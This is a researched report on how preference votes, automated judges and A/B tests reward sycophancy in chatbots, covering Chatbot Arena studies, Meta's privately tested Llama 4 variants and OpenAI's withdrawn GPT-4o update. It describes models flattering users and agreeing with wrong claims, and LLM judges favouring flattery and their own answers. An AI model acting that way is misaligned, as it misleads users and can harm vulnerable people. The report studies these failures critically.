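Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. Under that explanation, the preference for agreeable answers should be broad and should be clear when the user is wrong. But the overall gaps are modest, and ties are the most common result. Many of the larger gaps occur where the user is right and agreement is appropriate. Where the user is wrong, the three datasets point in different directions.

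In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately with the user, and in 8.8% only the rejected answer did, a gap of 2.1 points. The gap was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Arena voters reacted more strongly to answers that challenged a user who was right. In 6.3% of pairs only the rejected answer did this, and in 2.2% only the preferred one did. Some of the preference for agreeable answers is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

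Arena users who made an invalid claim but invited criticism slightly favoured the less agreeable answer (the gap was −3.5). Users who were defensive or treated the matter as settled preferred validation more strongly.

Chatbot Arena fits the paper's conclusion less well than the other two datasets. Its voters' preference for agreement was stronger for invalid moral or interpersonal claims than for valid factual ones. The figure for the invalid claims is imprecise, since the paper reports any category with more than 100 comparisons, and near that minimum the margin of error would be around 13 points either way. But it would still be clearly above zero.

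A modest preference can also have a large effect once a developer selects for it. Excluding ties, Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. In the earlier calculation, a steady preference of 55% was enough for the more agreeable of two variants to win almost every contest of 1,000 votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreeing with users is rewarded. They didn't train a model on the choices they analysed, so they don't know how much of this it would learn.

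The differences between datasets may come partly from what raters thought they were doing. Arena voters pick the answer they like, often to a question about their own problem, while Community Alignment raters may be thinking more about values. If so, a developer could reduce the reward for flattery by changing the instructions and the mix of raters. This explanation would also fit the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who grade answers to their own prompts encourage more sycophancy than third parties do.

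The comparison can't isolate the effect of instructions, though, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and people. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who resist disagreement, while Community Alignment has more material about morality and self-image. Community Alignment's raters were also susceptible to flattery. Among those in the United States, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1, from 375 pairs. A proper test would give the same pairs of answers to raters with different instructions.

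### Criticism of the votes, and Arena's answers

Surge AI criticizes the votes much more harshly. The company sells human annotation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are worthless. It re-examined 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of those, the winning answer contained the claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches.

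The examples show that some voters reward plain errors, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Surge AI doesn't explain how it picked the votes, how many people re-read each one or how it treated ties. Someone who tossed a coin between the two answers would disagree with half of all decisive votes, so 52%, taken literally, would mean that the votes contain no information about quality as Surge AI judges it. That is hard to reconcile with other evidence, such as the larger Llama 3 model winning 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller one.

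Miroyan and colleagues ran a similar check with three expert annotators and 100 votes from Search Arena. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time. In the memory study described earlier, people who repeated their own comparisons after three days also agreed with themselves 68% of the time. Much of the disagreement between users and experts could therefore be ordinary inconsistency, or a difference in taste on questions with no single correct answer.

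Surge AI also claims that voters skim for two seconds and are swayed by long answers, heavy formatting and emojis, but it gives no timing data. The regressions support the claim about length and, less strongly, the one about formatting, but not the one about emojis. Surge AI's complaint that the site has no quality control is out of date or exaggerated, because Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns since September 2025. This kind of filter can catch people who click at random, but it probably won't catch sincere voters who are repeatedly fooled by confidently stated mistakes, since many other voters make the same choice.

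In November 2025 Arena added a leaderboard for expert prompts, chosen for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. Only 5.5% of prompts qualify. People who can write such prompts are presumably better at judging the answers, and Arena reports sharper differences between models on this leaderboard. However, the voting procedure is the same, and an expert who asks a hard question may still not know the answer.

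Arena has also corrected for biases unrelated to the answers. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into votes between two randomly chosen models. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. When Arena started counting these votes in May 2026, it added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit, as style control does for length. Assigning sides at random would eventually cancel out the left-side advantage, but the same-company advantage could keep helping developers whose models people already use.

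Arena's most direct response to the accuracy problem is a factuality score, which it introduced in July 2026. AI systems that look things up online checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the answer whose claims were more likely to be true won the factuality comparison. Models were not penalized for making no checkable claims. Arena then fits a single set of scores to the votes and the factuality results, giving factuality a 25% weight. The default leaderboard still leaves factuality out, so users have to switch this ranking on.

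In ordinary chat, models made about five claims per answer, and 87% of the checked claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower because errors cluster, and Arena acknowledges that its checks are pedantic.

Preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation across models. In the worked example of selection, accuracy rises whenever it correlates positively with the quick score, so choosing among all these models by votes should improve factuality a little. The correlation could be different among one developer's finalists. In Arena's data on successive releases, preference scores have risen at nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's flagship models have steadily become more factual at the same time. The factuality of Google's and Anthropic's flagship models stayed roughly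 the same over the year before the analysis.

Asking voters to score accuracy separately may not improve their judgments much. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers containing factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy and other qualities separately made automated judges significantly better, particularly on facts, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments. Arena has since added other measures, including a ranking of agents by what happens in real working sessions.

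### Automated judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges. Since July 2026, Arena has also displayed automated ratings for new models while human votes accumulate (Arena, 2026). An automated judge can read every word without fatigue, but it has its own biases, and those involving flattery can be worse than people's.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues compared how people and language models judge pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. For sycophancy, they wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote each answer to make it more flattering while keeping the rest of the content similar. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the sycophantic version about half the time. The three automated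 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred it about 75 to 85% of the time.

With 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, far too small to explain the difference. Reward models were much closer to people on sycophancy, but they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on vague answers and jargon.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why the human result looks inconsistent with the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena. The flattery in this experiment was often blatant, such as praise for the user's insightful question, and the raters were reading praise meant for somebody else. Arena voters read answers to their own questions, and an agreeable answer there may only accept the user's account of events. The three judges are older models, so their exact rates may not apply to current ones.

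Feuer et al. (2025) report in *Style Outweighs Substance* that automated judges put style ahead of factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety or knowledge. According to Arena (2026), language models acting as judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them.

The instructions given to an automated judge can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony gave credit to answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They picked 20 values whose rules seemed likely to favour sycophancy and trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the resulting grades. For comparison, they trained other copies with rules that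 favoured the opposite of each value.

After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the rules that promoted these values and 36.9% under the opposite rules. Promoting the value led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, some made the model more sycophantic and others less.

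## Llama 4 and the private testing of many versions

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two language models that anyone could download. Meta promoted Maverick partly by citing an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", according to the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*. (Elo is an older rating system whose name people still use for Arena's Bradley-Terry scores.) That score put the experimental version second on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

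Three days later LMArena released more than 2,000 votes on Llama 4, with the prompts and answers. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and LMArena promised to update its own policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Its rank fell when LMArena later controlled for style and tone.

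LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By 11 April it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Visitors to the leaderboard still couldn't tell from the name that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

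The gap of thirty places suggests that tuning a model for conversation can greatly change how voters rank it. The votes can't show whether the tuning also made the answers less accurate. Meta used the more popular version for publicity and released the plainer one, so the leaderboard didn't determine which version people got.

Soon afterwards, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a Maverick that could be near the top of Arena's leaderboard, and that the released version had no such tuning (Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*). He also said that optimising too much for such benchmarks had "led us astray", because it had not produced the best product, the most usage or the best feedback in Meta's own assistant. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to play down the leaderboard, where his model was by then 35th,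 and he gave no figures. If he was right, though, Arena's voters and the users of Meta's assistant wanted different things. Usage and feedback, the measures Meta preferred, don't test accuracy either.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His description covers benchmarks beyond Chatbot Arena. He also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) reports that Meta restructured its AI work and released no new language model for a year.

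### How researchers found the private variants

Before the launch, Meta tested many versions on Chatbot Arena under codenames. Singh and colleagues discovered them with a script that held about 150 conversations a day on the site between January and March 2025. The script asked each pair of anonymous models who they were and, in some cases, who had trained them. It then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena ignores votes from conversations like these, so the script's 5,864 conversations should not have affected the rankings.

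Some of the models had names, such as kronus, polus and deep-inertia, that didn't appear on any public leaderboard. When a model's answers consistently named a company as its maker, the researchers attributed the model to that company. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. A smaller search, on the leaderboard that covers questions about images, brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers couldn't identify the makers of another 14 models.

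A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Private models from Nvidia answered that they were built on Meta's Llama, and several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Singh and colleagues attributed those models to Nvidia and LMArena, but they may have missed similar cases. The evidence for most of Meta's 27 models is fairly good, since twenty of them identified themselves as Meta's at least eight times. The other seven, all called "unicorn-engine" followed by a number, did so between one and four times each. LMArena did not dispute the count in its published reply.

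The script could not collect the private scores, so outsiders don't know how much the 27 variants differed or what Meta did with the results. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this stake. They began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

### What a developer gains from the best of many scores

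Singh and colleagues' main argument is that the winner's curse inflates scores when a developer tests N variants and publishes only the best. They prove that the published score is higher on average than that of a single variant chosen in advance, as long as the scores vary at all. For scores that follow a bell curve, they estimate the gain as

gain ≈ √(σ² + s²) × √(2 ln N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, which are the scores they would get from unlimited votes, and s is the standard deviation of the random error in each score. Against evenly matched opponents, s is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

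The researchers also simulated the process by generating votes for variants with an average score of 1,200, fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and keeping the best variant. With 20 variants, the winner scored about 50 points above the average. One summary in the paper still contains an older figure, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants.

A gain of 50 points from testing 20 variants requires the variants' true scores to have a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 25 points. The researchers had to assume this spread because they had no private scores to measure it from.

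The researchers tried private testing themselves, first with the two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B mentioned earlier. They then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been strong candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, as is usual, the 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably not all luck. But the researchers describe these scores as the "extreme ends" of what the two versions obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

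Private testing also gives developers data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three. To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different proportions of Arena conversations in the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

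| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at winning comparisons on Arena-style prompts without gaining knowledge. Some of the improvement may still be useful, since a multiple-choice test can't measure how well a model explains something or follows instructions.

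### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. LMArena says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It says large companies tested more models because they built more, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

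LMArena calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would raise the published score by only about 11 points, and that this advantage would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. Any larger gain would have to come from a better model. LMArena also said that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread unrelated to the site, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It wrote that Chatbot Arena helps developers find their best models, "and that is a good thing".

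LMArena also objected to the training experiment because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an automated judge and no human votes. This does limit what the experiment shows about the leaderboard. Another dispute, over how much of the site's data went to open models, has mostly gone away. LMArena put the open models' share at 40.9% and complained that the paper had left out models such as Llama. The revised paper puts the share at 38.6%.

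The two sides disagree mainly about variants that differ, and are closer on the effect of luck than the argument suggests. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain for small numbers of variants. An exact calculation gives about 14, not far from LMArena's 11.

The next table gives the results of the exact calculation for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each. The spread is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, and its three values are illustrative.

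| | Identical variants | Spread of 10 points | Spread of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's average lead over a typical variant | 13 | 24 | 42 |
| Part due to luck | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| Lead that remains after unlimited new votes | 0 | 17 | 38 |

LMArena is right that new votes remove the part of a model's score due to luck, but this takes a while if the old votes stay in the calculation. A lucky 11-point advantage from 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 more votes, and 1.1 points after 27,000 more.

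LMArena is also right that the rest is not an error in the score. Singh and colleagues call it a selection bias that never vanishes, but if the developer releases the variant it tested, voters do prefer that variant by 38 points. The complaint about fairness is separate. In another of the researchers' simulations, a developer with weaker models on average overtakes a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submits one. The winning model's rank reflects voters' preferences, but it is weak evidence of which developer generally builds better models.

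However, a developer could get most or all of a 38-point lead from variants that differ only in answer length, since LMSYS estimated that a length advantage of one standard deviation added about 43 points. New voters with the same taste would confirm the lead. LMArena's argument about new votes therefore rebuts the claim that the winner was lucky, but doesn't show that it won for a good reason.

LMArena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) replied that this policy lets a developer test dozens of variants and publish the best. He asked for a footnote on each leading model stating how many variants the developer had tried and how they scored. For Llama 4, the footnote would have shown whether all 27 variants scored well, which would have suggested a strong family of models,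 or whether one scored far above the rest, which would have suggested luck or special tuning.

### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

Without such a footnote, an outsider can still estimate how many hidden attempts would be enough to explain a published lead. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) develops a way to calculate this number. It depends on how closely the variants' scores move together, because variants that get the same questions right and wrong offer few separate chances of a lucky score. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants call for the same caution as 5 to 19 independent ones.

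Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by automatic tests. The top model's lead over the nearest rival from another developer was statistically significant if nobody had selected among variants. In the basic calculation, the lead remained significant with up to about 13 to 17 hidden attempts, depending on how similar the variants were assumed to be, but not with 27. When they also allowed for uncertainty in quantities estimated from the winner's own results, the limit fell to eight attempts under one of their main assumptions.

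Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of models from different developers that were neighbours on the leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even before accounting for any hidden testing.

Chatbot Arena leaves more room for luck than a fixed test does, because each copy of a model faces different prompts, opponents and voters. This is how the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B ended up 17 points apart. On a fixed test, identical copies that answer the same way get the same score, so submitting both gains nothing.

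*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) also finds that first place is unreliable. Its researchers used data modelled on a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and repeatedly redrew the prompts. The reported winner was truly the best model between 0 and 58% of the time, depending on the task. At 95% confidence, between 8 and 35 models could plausibly be the best. A simulation of Chatbot Arena showed similar instability.

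### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, by researchers at MIT and IBM, used real votes. The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. The estimate can miss rankings that would change if a few votes were removed, but recalculating the scores confirms the changes it does find.

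| Source of votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. One of the previews had lost those votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

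These are the two votes whose removal affects the result most, and removing two at random would almost never change which model ranks first. The result mainly means that the two previews were nearly tied. Basketball rankings can change in a similar way, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes the top team. The top rank on MT-bench is harder to change, which the researchers attribute to its expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gap at the top may have been wider.

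A near tie matters less to a developer choosing between two finalists than to a reader who takes first place as proof of quality. If voters like two variants almost equally, the developer loses almost no popularity by picking the less popular one. The variants could still differ considerably in accuracy, so the developer has good reason to choose between them with an accuracy test.

Retiring old models can also distort a ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had averaged ten or fewer votes over about seven weeks in spring 2025, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. In the researchers' simulation, four models competed while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order, because its old results still counted but it could not compete on the new tasks.

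### The rules on private testing now

Arena last updated its policy on 30 April 2026. A developer that tests a model before release must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If Arena finds a difference, it takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version. The same happens if the developer doesn't make the model public within two weeks of the score's release. Developers must also give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

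Developers may still test several variants, within the site's capacity. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each variant gets an anonymous label and usually stays on the site until its score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Arena then gives the developer the result privately. The developer can withdraw a variant early. If the developer releases a variant, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

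Arena has therefore dealt with the mismatch in the Llama 4 case, and its preliminary label deals with some of the luck. It has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main proposal, to publish the score of every variant tested and set a fixed limit on how many can be tested at once, for example three. Arena presents private testing as a way for the public to influence which models companies release.

The new rule may even give developers more reason to release likable models. In 2025 Meta could advertise a version tuned for voters and release a plainer one. Now a developer that wants the higher rank has to release the version that voters preferred.

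## The ChatGPT update that users liked in trials and OpenAI withdrew

In the same month that Meta released Llama 4, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to a version that users had preferred in trials. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained its review steps and the technical causes in a post on 2 May 2025, but wrote as if this version had been the only candidate. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reconstructs how the company chose it from several.

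### How HH won

The employees said engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, to improve science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. The team kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users liked the answers from one version, which staff called HH, better and were more likely to return every day.

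Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the product, and that some colleagues didn't see why usage should matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, defends the measure by saying that people come back to something useful.

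That argument is reasonable, and return rate has one advantage over a thumbs up because by the next day some users have acted on an answer and found out whether it worked. But many never find out, and people also come back for praise or because the last answer ended with an offer to continue. A very good answer may leave a user with no reason to return. In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. HH did better on return rate as well as immediate preference, so OpenAI got no warning from the slower measure.

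Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a vibe check on HH. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite these concerns.

OpenAI also acknowledges that it overrode its testers, but describes a vaguer warning. It says some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, and sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. OpenAI may mean only that nobody had told testers to look for sycophancy, which would fit the employees' version. If the team did name the problem before launch, managers had a specific warning that they could have tested within days, which would have been easier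 to act on than a general sense that something was off.

### Released on Friday, withdrawn on Monday

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its *Model Release Notes* describe subtle changes that made GPT-4o more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

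Users complained immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes another user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to it than they realised. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

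The complaints don't prove that the A/B test mismeasured users' tastes. People who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of its users, and neither account includes figures showing that average approval fell after the launch. HH may have remained popular with most people while it embarrassed the company. Many of the critics also deliberately fed the model bad ideas to see whether it would object, which participants in an A/B test have little reason to do.

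OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said GG had "more balanced behavior". But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG's answers were slightly more concise than the previous version's and had fewer emojis, so a correction for length and formatting like Arena's would not have exposed its sycophancy.

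GG's history also shows a weakness in comparing each new version only with the last. If every update is slightly more flattering than the one before, each can pass as a small change. HH was a big enough change for people to notice. OpenAI then returned to GG, which may already have drifted toward flattery, much as accuracy fell further with each round of selection in the worked example.

### The causes OpenAI gave

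OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written principles for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets the model draw on earlier conversations. Engineers had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

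Suppose, for example, that adding flattery to an answer lowers its primary reward by 0.5 points, and that each of three changes to training adds 0.2 points for flattery. With any one change, flattery still loses 0.3 points, so training discourages it. With all three, it gains 0.1 points and training encourages it. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would find no problem with any of them. Real training doesn't switch so abruptly, but the example shows why a developer has to test the combined model for the behaviour it is worried about.

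OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its staff stressed different parts of the problem. In its first statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These explanations are compatible, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

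OpenAI was already training on users' preferences before this update added the thumbs reward. To Vima reports that people involved in training GPT-4o told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that relying on user feedback produced what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump in daily active users. According to passages of the article quoted by the blogger ziyunli, early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing user feedback could make the model unsafe.

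If that is right, OpenAI had found how to make a model much more popular without making it much more capable. In the worked example's terms, likability rose steeply while accuracy hardly changed. The evidence is anonymous and includes no figures, and tests of science and reasoning wouldn't measure improvements in everyday advice. Still, this account helps explain why GG was sycophantic before OpenAI added the thumbs reward.

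It also suggests why the A/B test was a poor safeguard. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had already rewarded HH for earning a thumbs up, so a good test result showed mainly that the training had worked. To catch a flaw in the reward, OpenAI needed a measure that wasn't already part of it.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's tests before launch measured it. Results from the automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its measures of made-up facts and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI was working on a sycophancy test, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

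### What users and staff were judging

The vibe check involved far fewer people than the A/B test. OpenAI says its experts spend "significant time" with each new model, but their judgment of HH was still subjective, like the users'. The experts noticed the problem because they were answering a different question than the users were.

| | Users in the A/B test | Staff in the vibe check |
|---|---|---|
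| What they saw | Answers to their own requests | Answers to whatever they tried in order to examine the model |
| What OpenAI learned from them | Which answers they liked, and how they used ChatGPT | Whether the model's general behaviour seemed right |
| Standard | Their own satisfaction | The Model Spec, combined with professional taste |
| Form of the result | Averages over many people | Objections that described a behaviour |

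A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant has little reason to object, because it might be. A tester who submits a good plan and a terrible one and gets the same praise for both knows that the praise is worthless. The tester also has a written standard that counts flattery as a fault, even when it is pleasant. Adding more users to the A/B test would not have provided that comparison or that standard.

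Averages also hide harm to a small group. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. Even if a flattering model harmed all seven, the average rating would barely change. If they used the model more as a result, the usage figures would improve.

A short look can also reveal excessive praise, because a model's tone is more consistent than its accuracy. Testers could not have learned from the same few conversations whether HH made more factual errors than GG.

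One success doesn't show that vibe checks are reliable. The public knows about this objection because a scandal followed, and OpenAI hasn't said how often testers disliked updates that turned out fine. Neither account mentions an objection to GG, which had similar faults. Model Behavior also has its own tastes, having spent years turning ChatGPT from what the reporters call a prudent robot into a warm, empathetic friend.

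The weight an objection deserves depends on how often testers object to sound models. Suppose that one candidate in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers object to 80% of the faulty candidates and 20% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 31%. These rates are invented, but at similar rates most objections would be false alarms, and a manager who cancelled every update that felt off to testers would discard many sound ones. The threefold increase in probability would still justify delaying the release for a few days to test for the specific fault. With HH, that could have meant giving the model a few hundred flawed plans and counting how often it praised them.

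### What changed in 2025

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B results look good, a policy that would have stopped the release of HH. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

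In June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The company had intended the update to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags, according to the release notes.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was the first big test of the new approach. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. If the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, the scores may overstate the improvement, for the same reason that thumbs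 were a poor test of HH. Even so, the new A/B tests measured sycophancy in live traffic, which the April test had not done.

Many users disliked the result and called GPT-5 colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Experts who tested both models for Common Sense Media and Stanford found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

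OpenAI continued to add safety tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The addendum covers an update of 3 October 2025, for which OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and reports 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards for mental health conversations.

The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company-wide target like this gives managers a reason to favour whichever variant brings people back, though it doesn't require them to choose it. Smarter models may not have helped much in meeting the target, as several employees told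 The Information that gains in intelligence didn't seem to matter to most ChatGPT users.

In December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", Schechner and colleagues report. He apparently thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from its popularity. He also wrote that OpenAI should top LM Arena, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. ChatGPT still missed its target of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

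### OpenAI's practice in 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. People briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal that the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. Altman had earlier said that some users "really love" the model and that it was causing others harm they didn't want.

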